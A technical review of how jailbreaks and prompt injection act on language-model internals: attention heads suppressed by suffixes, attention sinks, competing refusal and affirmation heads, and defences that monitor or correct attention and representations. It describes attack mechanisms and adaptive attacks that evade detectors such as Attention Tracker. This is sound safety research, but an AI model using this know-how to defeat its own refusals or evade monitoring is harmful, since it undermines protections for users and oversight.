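The exponential has no counterpart in attention. It describes how much token *j* has faded by the time the model reaches token *n*, and every token in between contributes to the fading. Suppose the state is a single number, *A* = −1, and the suffix is 20 tokens long. If Δ is 0.005 at each of those tokens, the request keeps 90% of its strength. If the suffix raises Δ to 0.15, the request keeps only 5%. The request put the same content into the state in both cases, but the second suffix made it fade, which has much the same effect as drawing a transformer's attention elsewhere.

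Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether refusal depends on this selectivity. They found that Δ distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.95 on prompts matched for wording. But when they replaced Δ with a constant, the model refused 23 of 24 prompts, compared with 22 before. Fixing *B* instead lowered refusals to 20. Refusal in this model evidently doesn't depend on Δ varying with the input, at least while *B* and *C* still can.

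That leaves open whether a jailbreak works by changing these quantities. To test this, a researcher could run the model on an adversarial suffix but replace the values of Δ, *B* and *C* with those from a random suffix of the same length. If the attack still worked, it would have to act through the content *x*. If it failed, the jailbreak would depend on routing even in a model without attention.

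## Which attention heads are suppressed, and by which tokens

An attention head multiplies attention weights by content, so redirected attention and changed content can both change its output. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin and colleagues examined which heads lose their refusal signal under attack, which keep it, and which words in the prompt determine this. They used the pairs of refused requests and successful jailbreaks that passed their filter, 176 for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. The jailbreaks included GCG suffixes, AutoDAN templates and many-shot prompts.

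### Tracing the refusal direction backwards

In these models, the refusal direction is stable in the middle layers but rarely appears in the early ones. Yin and colleagues took it from layer 12 of Llama-3 and layer 14 of Llama-2. An early head can still contribute to refusal by writing something that later heads turn into a refusal signal. To find such contributions, the researchers used a property of linear maps:

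⟨*Wx*, *r*⟩ = ⟨*x*, *W*ᵀ*r*⟩

Here *W* is a head's OV circuit, *x* is the head's input, and *r* is the refusal direction. The left side measures how far the head's output points along *r*. The right side is the same number, calculated by comparing the input with the direction *W*ᵀ*r*. For example, if a head turns information about weapons into a refusal signal, *W*ᵀ*r* points towards information about weapons.

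The sum of these new directions over all the heads in a layer is the target for the layer below, and repeating this step extends the trace down to layer 0. Each head's score is how far its output points along its own direction at the end of the instruction.

The trace leaves out MLP layers, which aren't linear. It also ignores attention weights, so it shows which content would matter if later heads read it in full. The algorithm as printed has a further problem. Whatever an early head writes stays in the residual stream, so the target for the layer below should be

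*r*<sub>below</sub> = *r* + Σ *W*ᵀ*r*, summed over the heads in the layer

The printed algorithm omits the first term, so it counts only routes that pass through a head in every later layer. For a head in layer 2 of Llama-3, such a route is a chain of ten heads. The algorithm misses anything the head writes directly along the refusal direction. If the experiments used this version, the scores of the earliest heads are hard to interpret by themselves, and the evidence for those heads' role depends on the results of intervening on them.

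### Heads that change under attack

For each head, Yin and colleagues estimated how its scores were distributed on harmless instructions, refused requests and successful jailbreaks. They then compared these distributions by their overlap:

overlap = ∫ min(*p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*), *p*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)) d*x*

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no values in common. The researchers kept the heads whose scores on harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than 0.5. Among these, they looked for heads whose scores on refused requests and on jailbreaks also overlapped by less than 0.5, and sorted them by whether the attack lowered or raised the average score.

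| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads examined | 416 | 480 |
| Sensitive to harm, stable under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Sensitive to harm, suppressed by attack | 21 | 20 |
| Sensitive to harm, strengthened by attack | 17 | 19 |

The heads in the last row can be called "robust heads" because the paper describes their activation as robust, although by definition their scores rise. Most of them are in layers 5 to 12, while more than 60% of the suppressed heads are in layers 0 to 3.

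Most of the heads that distinguish harmful from harmless requests were stable under attack (68% in Llama-3 and 52% in Llama-2), though the paper discusses this group the least. A successful jailbreak evidently leaves much of the model's response to harm in place.

The number of suppressed heads depends on the cutoff. In Llama-3, it falls to 7 with a cutoff of 0.4 and rises to 45 with 0.6. The ranking of heads by overlap, however, hardly changes with heavier or lighter smoothing of the distributions.

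### Suppressing eight heads

To test whether the suppressed heads matter, Yin and colleagues ran the models on plain harmful requests. They subtracted a multiple of each suppressed head's direction from its output, intervening on one more head at a time. With eight heads, the attack success rate rose from about 0 to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. With all the suppressed heads, it reached 99.5% and 83.7%. The same intervention on equal numbers of randomly chosen heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%, with wide variation between runs.

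This is strong evidence that weakening a few heads is enough to break refusal, which is all the researchers claim. However, the control matches only the number of heads. A change in layer 0 can affect every later layer, and the size of the subtracted vector can differ between heads. A stricter control would use other heads in the same early layers, or the same heads with a random vector of equal length.

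The sample answers also suggest that some intermediate results are only partial jailbreaks. With four heads suppressed, Llama-2 in one answer first declined to write a fraudulent email, then wrote it. Llama-3, when asked how to evade the screening tools of DNA-synthesis labs, offered a guide to using the tools instead.

Suppressing eight heads had little effect in the larger Llama-3-70B, where only 40 pairs passed the filter. The success rate was about 7%, compared with a baseline of 6%. Suppressing 20 heads raised it to 76%, and suppressing about 40 raised it to 97%. Forty heads in the 70B model and eight in the 8B model are the same share of each model's total, about 0.8%.

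The intervention doesn't show how a jailbreak suppresses these heads, because it writes negative content directly into their outputs without changing their attention weights. A jailbreak could cause the same drop by drawing attention away from the request, supplying text with opposing content, or both. The intervention also doesn't rule out redirected attention in later layers, where heads compute their queries from the altered residual stream.

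It also doesn't show that real jailbreaks depend on these heads. The reverse experiment would help test this by replacing the suppressed heads' outputs in a successful jailbreak with those from the refused run, then checking whether the model refuses again.

### What each token contributes

Yin and colleagues then used their token-level score to find which tokens suppressed the heads. The score standardises a token's content against the head's scores on harmless instructions, then multiplies it by the token's attention weight. The attention weights sum to one, so the token scores add up to the head's total score, measured in standard deviations from its usual level on harmless instructions.

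The tokens of the harmful request contributed about the same to both groups of heads, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The text added by the jailbreak had a median contribution of about −1.5 in suppressed heads and +1.5 in robust heads. In Llama-3-70B, the medians for the added text were about −4 and +2.

The researchers defined suppressed heads as those whose average falls under attack and robust heads as those whose average rises, so the totals had to move in opposite directions. The new finding is that the split arises at the jailbreak's tokens rather than the request's.

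The score can't separate rerouting from changed content, but a token's score is negative only if its content is below the head's average on harmless prompts. If a suppressed head merely shifted its attention from the request to ordinary harmless text, its total would fall to about zero. The added text contributes −1.5, so its content must either oppose refusal or barely promote it in a head where ordinary text usually promotes it somewhat.

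Yin and colleagues take the request's near-zero contribution to mean that the two groups of heads respond to the harmful words in the same way, but it would also be near zero if both groups had almost stopped attending to the request. Comparing it with the contribution of the same tokens when the model refuses would help distinguish these explanations. For an appended suffix, any drop from the refused run to the jailbroken one would have to be due to lost attention, since the suffix can't change the request's content.

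### Suppressed heads in the first layer

Some suppressed heads are in layer 0, where the two mechanisms are easier to separate. No head has yet moved information between tokens, so the content at each token depends only on that token. A jailbreak that keeps the request's wording therefore can't change the content of those words in layer 0, even by putting text in front of them. The query at the last template token is also the same in every prompt.

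Each token in the vocabulary therefore has a fixed score, and a head in this layer computes a weighted average of these scores. Apart from small effects of distance, added text can change the average only by taking some of the attention and bringing in its own tokens' scores.

One suppressed head in layer 0 of Llama-2 shows that redirected attention and changed content both matter. Its scores peak at about 0.3 for refused requests and −0.2 for jailbreaks. Adding text that scores zero could only move the average from 0.3 towards zero. To bring it down to −0.2, the jailbreak's tokens must score below −0.2 on average and receive much of the head's attention. If the request's tokens still average 0.3 and the jailbreak's average −0.4, the jailbreak's tokens need about 71% of the attention.

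A head like this can't distinguish a jailbreak from a harmless story with similar vocabulary. Its suppression might therefore be a side effect of adding a lot of text, and have little to do with why the jailbreak works. The thousands of failed attacks would make a good control, but Yin and colleagues discarded them when they filtered the data. If failed attacks suppress the same heads just as strongly, the suppression can't be what makes an attack succeed.

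### What the robust heads respond to

Yin and colleagues describe the robust heads as an important source of persistent representations of harmful meaning. Their own attribution suggests that the heads may instead be responding to the style of jailbreaks, such as talk of unrestricted characters or strings of odd symbols. The heads' extra activity comes from the jailbreak's text, and the harmful request contributes almost nothing. Putting harmless requests into the same templates would test this. If the heads stayed just as active, they would be responding to the template rather than the harm. The result would also matter for the detector that Yin and colleagues built from heads that separate harmful from harmless prompts.

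The robust heads account for only a small part of the activity that survives an attack. The researchers measured the average size of the refusal-related activations in later layers, up to layer 25:

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.0086 | 0.397 |
| Jailbreak | 0.0062 | 0.222 |
| Jailbreak, robust heads suppressed | 0.0053 | 0.181 |

The jailbreaks reduced this activity by 28% in Llama-3 and 44% in Llama-2. Suppressing the robust heads removed 14% of the remaining activity in Llama-3 and 18% in Llama-2, so most of it has other sources. The measure is also unsigned, so a head that pushes strongly against refusal raises the average as much as one that pushes equally strongly towards it. A high value therefore doesn't prove that the refusal signal has survived.

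### Suffix tokens as attention sinks

The first-layer example requires the added text to take a great deal of attention, and the way models handle unused attention makes this easier. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when no token is useful to it. MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* explains that models put this unused attention on the first few tokens and produce gibberish in long conversations if the software deletes those tokens to save memory. Gu, Pang and colleagues found such attention sinks across language models, including small ones, even where the first token has no important meaning.

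*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) connects the success of adversarial suffixes to the attention sinks that form in them. Amplifying the sinks' influence increased attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. The 276% increase must come from a fairly weak attack, because a success rate can grow that much only if it starts below about 27%.

The paper traces the effect to content as well as attention. The sink tokens cause changes along the refusal direction that add up across layers, leaving the residual stream much less aligned with refusal. Ordinary attention sinks, by contrast, absorb attention harmlessly. The result agrees with Ball, Hasrati and colleagues' finding that suffixes transfer better the further they push activations away from refusal.

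The content of a sink can matter more than the attention it takes from the request, as an invented example shows. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to the first token, 0.2 to the request and 0.1 to everything else. Only the request has content along the refusal direction, at +4, so the head writes 0.8 along that direction. A suffix token with a content of −1 then takes half of all the attention, which halves every other weight if the head's query stays the same. The lost attention to the request lowers the head's output by 0.4, and the suffix token's content lowers it by another 0.5, to −0.1.

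| | Weight before | Weight after | Content | Written before | Written after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Request | 0.20 | 0.10 | +4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Other tokens | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suffix sink | – | 0.50 | −1 | – | −0.5 |

The head's total falls from 0.8 to −0.1. The request's lost attention lowers the total by 0.4, and the sink's own content lowers it by 0.5. Of the 0.50 of attention that the sink gains, 0.35 comes from the first token, where it was idle, and only 0.10 comes from the request. If the sink's content were −0.2, the sink would lower the total by only 0.1, and lost attention would account for most of the drop.

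The amplifying and weakening experiments can't distinguish these cases. Even changing only the attention weights would have two effects, because a sink that receives less attention contributes less of its content and leaves more attention for the request. Setting the sink's content to zero while keeping the attention weights frozen, as suggested earlier for whole suffixes, would separate the two effects.

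### Heads that favour answering

The jailbreaks described so far weaken a refusal signal. A jailbreak could also strengthen whatever favours an answer, without changing the refusal signal. In *JailbreakScope* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues looked for both effects in five Llama and Vicuna models under seven kinds of jailbreak.

They began with a classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and found the words that its direction most favours at each end. For Llama-2-7B, these were words like "Sorry" and "Sure". They then scored each head and MLP layer by how much its output raises the first word over the second:

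refusal score = (contribution to "Sorry") − (contribution to "Sure")

In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 (the refusal head) contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and one in layer 26 (the affirmation head) contributed most to answering harmless ones. The table gives each head's average activity as a fraction of its normal level, measured on harmful requests for the refusal head and on harmless requests for the affirmation head. DeepInception is a jailbreak that nests the request in layers of fiction, and GPTFuzz produces variations on handwritten templates.

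| Prompt | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The paper concludes that all jailbreaks suppress refusal components and strengthen affirmation components. In this model, DeepInception and two jailbreaks not shown in the table clearly do both. But GCG leaves the refusal head fully active and adds an affirmation signal nearly as strong as the one on a harmless request, while GPTFuzz does almost the opposite. In the other four models, GCG lowered the refusal head's activity by 1% to 27%.

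The GCG result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of rerouting. If the suffix had kept the relevant heads from attending to the request, a refusal head this late in the model should have been suppressed, like the eight heads that Arditi and colleagues studied in Qwen 1.8B. In Llama-2-7B, the refusal signal seems to arrive and then be outweighed by a competing one. When He and colleagues translated the residual stream into words for one GCG prompt, both "Sure" and "Sorry" were among the top five candidates, and "Sure" pulled ahead in the last few layers.

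The scale may saturate near 1 and hide moderate changes. PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, and GCG both leave the refusal head at 0.9997 of its normal level, and many other entries are also within about a thousandth of 1.

AutoDAN is puzzling in another way, because its prompts barely activate the affirmation head and leave most of the refusal signal in place. This is partly because some successful jailbreaks start with a refusal. When He and colleagues followed one AutoDAN prompt token by token, the refusal head was active at first and the model apologised, but then the head's activity faded and the model answered. Measurements at the last template token can't explain that change, because it happens after the response has begun.

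He and colleagues also found that the classifier was more likely to rate jailbreaks as harmless when they had a larger effect on these heads and MLP layers, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.79. Some correlation was to be expected, because these components write to the residual stream that the classifier reads, and the researchers used the classifier's own direction to choose the words that define the components.

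Showing that affirmation components matter requires an intervention. Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, in *Circuit Discovery Helps To Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), identified a network of heads and MLP layers in Llama-2-7B that produces affirmative answers to jailbreaks. Disabling this network only while the model predicted its first token cut attack success by up to 80%. Disabling the components that produce affirmative answers can therefore make an attack fail, even if nothing strengthens refusal. The same components may also help the model answer harmless questions, so it would be important to check that it still can without them.

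### Safety heads and continuation heads

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* tests both sides of this competition with a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to carry on with a text. In Llama-2-7B, the researchers took the ten heads with the largest patching effects and set each one's output to zero. They called a head a safety head if this made the jailbreak succeed more often, and a continuation head if it made the jailbreak succeed less often.

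They then took up to three heads of one kind and multiplied their outputs by five. The table shows the attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests.

| | Unchanged | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

Multiplying a head's output changes its content but not its attention weights. The results show that the balance between the two kinds of head can decide the outcome, but not that the jailbreak shifts this balance by changing content. The models also wrote at most 32 tokens per answer, too few to show whether a model that began to comply continued to do so.

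The important heads that He and colleagues found in Llama-2 were mostly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27, later than the heads that Yin and colleagues found in the same model. Much of this difference comes from the methods. Yin and colleagues didn't look beyond layer 14, while He and colleagues measured direct effects on the first word of the answer, which favours late layers. An early head could help build the refusal signal that a late head turns into an apology, and a jailbreak might interfere at either stage.

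Heads that protect against the same jailbreak can also have different functions in different models. The researchers told the models to accept harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, so that a model could show it recognised harm without refusing. With its safety heads switched off, Llama-2 recognised only 51.5% of harmful requests, down from 89.0%. Qwen2.5-7B still recognised 97.1%, the same as before. When the researchers instead amplified Qwen's safety heads fivefold, the figure fell to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused harmful requests even when it should have accepted them. Suppressing the safety heads would therefore make Llama-2 worse at recognising harm, whereas it would make Qwen2.5 less likely to refuse requests it still recognises as harmful.

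## Defences that monitor or correct attention

If a jailbreak works partly by redirecting attention, a defender can try to detect the change or undo it. A detector flags a prompt when its attention weights look abnormal. A correction changes those weights, or the information that attention heads copy through them, while the model runs. Detectors miss some attacks and block some harmless prompts. Corrections usually act on every prompt, so they make answers slightly worse for all users.

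### Hijacking suppression

Ben-Tov and colleagues present a correction called hijacking suppression in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. The method lists every contribution from a token in the user's message to one of the final template tokens, through any head in any layer. Gemma2-2B has 208 heads, so a 35-token message and five template tokens give 36,400 contributions. The method ranks these by attention weight, selects the top 1% (364 in this example) and multiplies each by 0.1. It requires no training or information about where a suffix begins.

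For each model, the researchers assembled 1,500 GCG prompts, of which 60% had succeeded, 20% had failed and 20% were borderline. The starting success rate of 60% therefore reflects their choice of prompts. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model (the win rate) and by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| | Attack success | Win rate | MMLU accuracy |
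|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

These are large reductions for a loss of about two points or less. But Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the defence only on GCG prompts, and not against an attacker who knew about it. They also didn't test it on plain harmful requests. Every prompt has a top 1%, which in a plain harmful request may well include the harmful words. Cutting those words' contributions to a tenth could weaken a refusal that would otherwise have worked.

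### Why suppression works without returning attention

Multiplying a token's contribution by 0.1 is the same as multiplying its attention weight by 0.1 after the softmax. The weights then sum to less than one, because the attention removed from the suffix doesn't go to other tokens. In the worked example, suppressing the adversarial suffix shrinks its contribution from −0.55 to about −0.06, which raises the head's output from 0.05 to about 0.55. A knockout also returns attention to the request, which raises the output to 1.33.

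The success of suppression suggests that the suffix's own contribution matters, as well as the attention it takes from the request. If the suffix only took attention, suppressing it in this way would leave the request's contribution as weak as before. The evidence is indirect, because the selected contributions can include some of the request's own, and because shrinking one part of a head's output changes the relative size of the rest.

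That second effect could be large in Gemma 2, which rescales each attention layer's output. In the earlier rescaling example, the request contributed 0.5 along the refusal direction, the suffix contributed 3 in an unrelated direction, and the refusal component after rescaling was only 0.16. If suppression cut the suffix's contribution to 0.3, the refusal component would rise to 0.86, even though the request had gained no attention and the suffix's contribution was never opposed to refusal. Suppression did work best in Gemma 2, the only one of the three models that rescales at this point, but the models differ in many other ways.

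Later heads may also attend to the request again, because the template tokens' queries change once the suffix writes less to those tokens. Recording the attention weights on the request before and after suppression would show how much of the recovery comes from this restored attention.

### Attention Sharpening

Hu and colleagues, who found that jailbreaks lower the attention rate, try to reverse the drop by changing the softmax. Their correction, Attention Sharpening, replaces a head's attention weight on each prompt token *j* with

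*a*′(*j*) = *S* · exp(*s*(*j*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*s*(*i*)/*T*), summed over every prompt token *i*

Here *s*(*j*) is the token's attention score before the softmax, and *S* is the head's total attention to the prompt, which stays the same. At a temperature *T* of 1, nothing changes. Below 1, the largest weights grow and the smaller ones shrink.

The formula does not favour the harmful words, so whether they gain attention depends on how a head distributes it. Suppose one harmful word has 0.15 of the attention, ten other tokens share 0.30 equally, and a 20-token suffix has 0.55. The table shows the effect of a temperature of 0.5 when the suffix's attention is spread evenly across its tokens and when it all falls on one of them.

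| | Before | After, suffix attention spread evenly | After, suffix attention on one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful word | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Suffix | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| Other tokens | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Sharpening more than triples the attention on the harmful word in the first case but halves it in the second. The second case is realistic, since suffix tokens tend to become attention sinks.

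Hu and colleagues argue that if attention settles on the attack text, the model may miss the harmful intent and so fail to give the attacker what they wanted. Attack success could therefore fall because the model refuses or because it loses track of the request. They report attack success and win rates under sharpening but not the attention rate, so it's unclear how often sharpening fixes the problem it was meant to fix.

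### Comparison with defences that alter the prompt

Hu and colleagues tested the method on jailbreaks that had already succeeded on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared sharpening with two defences that alter the prompt. Token Highlighter uses gradients to find the tokens that matter most to the jailbreak and shrinks their embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the model's input. SmoothLLM makes randomly altered copies of the prompt (20 in this test) and combines the model's answers.

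| | No defence | Attention Sharpening | Token Highlighter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Average win rate | 83.2% | 80.7% | 82.9% | 66.1% |
| Computation | Baseline | No extra passes | Two extra passes and gradient memory | About 20 times the baseline |

On these averages, Token Highlighter is slightly better than sharpening at both stopping attacks and preserving answers, but sharpening needs fewer computing resources. The results vary a lot between models. With sharpening, 28% of the jailbreaks still worked on Gemma2-9B and 75% on Mistral-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B, Token Highlighter cut attack success to 28%, and sharpening cut it only to 47%.

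SmoothLLM stops the most attacks but lowers the win rate by 17 points. The researchers meant to compare the defences at similar levels of attack success, but even the mildest SmoothLLM setting they tried, which alters an eighth of the prompt, was much stricter than sharpening. A milder setting might have lowered the win rate less.

They also repeated the GCG search against models with sharpening switched on. The attack's average success rate was 42% without the defence, 34% at a temperature of 0.4, and 23% at 0.2. The weaker models benefited most. At the lower temperature, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 63% to 11%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 11% to 9%. The lower temperature also reduces the win rate more, so a defender who wants to keep answers close to normal gets only modest protection from an adaptive attack.

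### Detecting prompt injection

Most attention-based detectors target prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model has to process, such as an email or a web page. The injected instructions needn't involve anything harmful, but as with jailbreaks, the added text may draw attention away from the words that should determine the answer.

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, measured how much attention the last token of the prompt gives to the original instruction. They selected the heads in which this amount drops reliably under attack:

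(μ<sub>normal</sub> − *k*σ<sub>normal</sub>) − (μ<sub>attack</sub> + *k*σ<sub>attack</sub>) > 0

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a head's attention to the instruction. With *k* set to 4, a head qualifies only if shifting each of the two means four standard deviations towards the other leaves them in the same order. About 0.3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B qualify, or roughly three of 1,024. The focus score is the average attention these heads give to the instruction, and the detector flags a prompt when the score falls below a threshold.

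On one standard test set, the selected heads distinguished attacks from normal prompts with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all the heads together. Across five models and two test sets, the AUROC for selected heads ranged from 0.97 to 1.00, even though Hung and colleagues chose the heads using only 30 generated sentences and one simple injection.

A detector with a high AUROC still needs a well-chosen threshold to work in practice. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that Attention Tracker made no errors on one benchmark. On another, its scores separated attacks from harmless inputs perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but the threshold was in the wrong place, so it missed 69% of the attacks while raising no false alarms.

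### Whether the attack is working

Models often ignore an injected instruction and finish the original task. Blocking such a prompt protects nobody and costs the user an answer. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, therefore train one linear classifier to predict whether a prompt contains an injection and another to predict whether the model will follow it. Both use the same quantity from each head:

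ρ = (attention to the instruction) / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data)

The system refuses only if both classifiers raise an alarm. Qin and colleagues measure unnecessary refusals as the share of attacks that the model resists but the defence blocks anyway. If a model resists 80 of 100 injections, a detector that blocks all 100 scores 100%, because it blocks all 80 that would have failed without it. They tested BASIS on six open models, including against adaptive attacks, and report that it substantially reduced unnecessary refusals while still detecting almost every injection.

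Attention seems to be a better guide to whether an injection is working than to whether one is present. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compared Attention Tracker's scores on successful and failed attacks, here oriented so that more attention to the untrusted text scores higher. The averages were 0.808 for successful attacks and 0.475 for failed ones on a Qwen model, and 0.771 and 0.522 on a Gemma model. Two detectors fitted to recognise injections or attack-related concepts were better at detecting the failed attacks. A model that has recognised an attack may be more likely to resist it, which would explain this result. The attention result fits the rerouting hypothesis, but attention could also shift because the model has already switched to the injected task.

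### Detectors for jailbreaks

Evidence on jailbreak detection is more limited. *Feint and Attack* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores prompts by how widely the model spreads its attention, combined with a related measure of uncertainty. When the score is high, the defence adds a warning that tells the model to look for harmful content before answering. On Llama-2-7B, this defence cut average attack success from 44.6% to 1.7%. But a plain safety reminder, with no attention measurement, cut it to 3.4%, so most of the protection probably comes from the warning. The paper doesn't report a false-positive rate.

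A score of this kind may also miss some suffixes, because a suffix token that becomes an attention sink concentrates attention, while a long, nested story may spread it widely. In the sharpening example, the suffix token receives 0.91 of the attention, which would make the head look unusually focused.

The signal can also disappear from one model to the next. *AttentionDefense* (2025) trained a classifier on how much attention models give to each part of the system prompt. This worked well with Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, but there was no clear signal in the newer Phi-3.5-mini, so a detector needs to be retested on each new model.

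### Attackers who know about the detector

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that testing a defence on a fixed collection of old attacks can make it look stronger than it is. For example, when *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* tested Attention Tracker with an adaptive attack, the share of injections it missed rose to 66% on one benchmark and 100% on the other.

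*AttnTrace* (2025), which uses attention weights to find the passage that caused a given output, held up better. In its adaptive test, it was hard for an attack to keep attention to the malicious passage low enough to escape detection while still controlling the output.

The difference may come from what each method measures. AttnTrace measures attention to the text that causes the harm, which must receive some attention to have any effect. Attention Tracker measures a few heads' attention to the original instruction, and an attack could work through other heads without affecting those. If so, a monitor should be harder to evade when it measures attention the attack needs. For a suffix jailbreak, that would mean monitoring the path from the suffix to the template tokens, which knockout experiments found to be critical. However, the suffix's location in a message isn't known in advance.

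### Changes that attention weights don't show

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that jailbreaks cause localised changes in averaged attention maps, but noted that attention alone doesn't encode meaning. A monitor that reads only attention weights therefore misses a jailbreak that changes only content, and correcting those weights wouldn't help much either.

Suppose a head gives a request 0.50 of its attention with or without a role-play introduction, but the introduction lowers the request's content from +4 to +0.8. The head's output along the refusal direction then falls from 2.0 to 0.4. Even if a correction raised the attention to 0.90, the output would be only 0.72.

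This limitation matters most for introductions, translations and changes of format, because they can change the content of the request's own tokens, which an appended suffix can't do. For requests in Yoruba or Zulu, for example, the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B contain little readable information about harm, so increasing attention to the request may recover none. Attention monitors can also miss jailbreaks that leave the refusal signal in place and add a stronger signal in favour of answering, as GCG appeared to do in Llama-2-7B.

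### Long harmless prompts

The opposite error occurs when a harmless prompt draws attention away from the instruction simply because it is long. Hung and colleagues reported that the focus score fell only slightly as they lengthened the data, and concluded that length has little effect.

In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, however, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) found that Attention Tracker works poorly for AI agents, which read long, structured outputs from software tools. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in such outputs, the detector's average AUROC over five models was 0.57, close to chance, although it scored 0.97 on a set of short prompts. The focus scores of harmless and attacked agent prompts largely overlapped. Selecting new attention heads on AgentDojo itself raised the AUROC only to 0.62.

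Part of the problem is that Attention Tracker keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction falls under attack. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads shifted the other way on AgentDojo. Kawasaki and Lee therefore use every head and give each a weight, which apart from a small stabilising term is

*w* = (μ<sub>attack</sub> − μ<sub>benign</sub>) / (σ²<sub>attack</sub> + σ²<sub>benign</sub>)

The detector now gives weight to heads that shift consistently in either direction and little weight to erratic ones. It reached 0.94 when trained on AgentDojo, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on the other three benchmarks. The AgentDojo sample had just 51 prompts, so the figures are uncertain, but the gap suggests that a detector needs training examples from the setting where it will run.

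In this study, attention features still transferred better across benchmarks than the residual stream in the last layer. When the researchers trained on one benchmark and tested on another, their detector averaged 0.79 and Attention Tracker 0.75, while a classifier using the residual stream averaged 0.58. Classifiers using earlier layers might have done better.

Even a small false-positive rate can be a serious problem when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million prompts are attacks, a detector that catches them all but wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in a hundred is real. The AUROCs above don't show whether any detector can catch most attacks at a much lower false-positive rate.

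### Getting access to the weights

Fast serving software usually computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full set of attention weights. To read these weights, Kawasaki and Lee had to use a slower method that stores one for every pair of tokens in every head. With 2,048 tokens, this raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes. The classifier that read the residual stream peaked at 2.2 gigabytes.

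Their detector needs to store only the last token's attention weights. In a model with 336 heads, a 2,048-token prompt produces about 1.4 billion weights, of which the detector needs fewer than 700,000. Hijacking suppression needs the weights only for the few template tokens, and sharpening can change the scores without storing any weights. But all three methods require changes to the code that computes attention, which operators of open models can make but customers of closed models can't. Hung and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models could release summary figures such as the focus score, though attackers could also use these figures to test their prompts.

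## Defences that read or steer internal representations

A jailbreak that evades attention monitors by changing only content still changes the residual stream. Representation-level detectors read that stream, or what the attention heads write to it, while the model processes the prompt. Reading these activations takes very little extra compute because the model already produces them. How well a detector works depends mostly on which signal it reads and at which tokens.

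### Refusal at the last token

The last template token is a natural place to measure the refusal signal, but it is also where a successful jailbreak weakens it.

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, built a detector of this kind for models that accept images as well as text. They convert the residual stream at the prompt's last token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then compare those scores with a list of words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "unable":

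*F*(*l*) = cos(*h*(*l*)*W*, *r*)

Here *h*(*l*) is the residual stream in layer *l*, and *W* is the matrix that turns it into vocabulary scores. The vector *r* has a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 everywhere else. The researchers use a few safe and unsafe examples to choose a range of layers. The detector combines *F* over those layers and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Its average AUROC over four test sets was 0.92 for LLaVA, 0.90 for CogVLM and 0.83 for Qwen-VL. The best competing method reached 0.80, 0.78 and 0.72.

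In the same experiments, jailbreaks produced a weaker refusal signal than direct requests, and the signal peaked in later layers. The later it peaked, the more often the attack succeeded. Combining many layers helps with a late peak, but the method still has a weakness, because the most successful attacks tend to produce the least signal. A result averaged over all unsafe prompts can hide this weakness, because it includes requests that the model would have refused anyway.

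Yin and colleagues read the same position but score each attention head separately. Their detector projects each head's output onto the refusal direction and standardises the result against harmless prompts. It keeps only the heads that clearly separate harmful from harmless prompts, then averages the highest scores. If an attack suppresses some heads, the detector can still use the others, including the robust heads, to flag the prompt.

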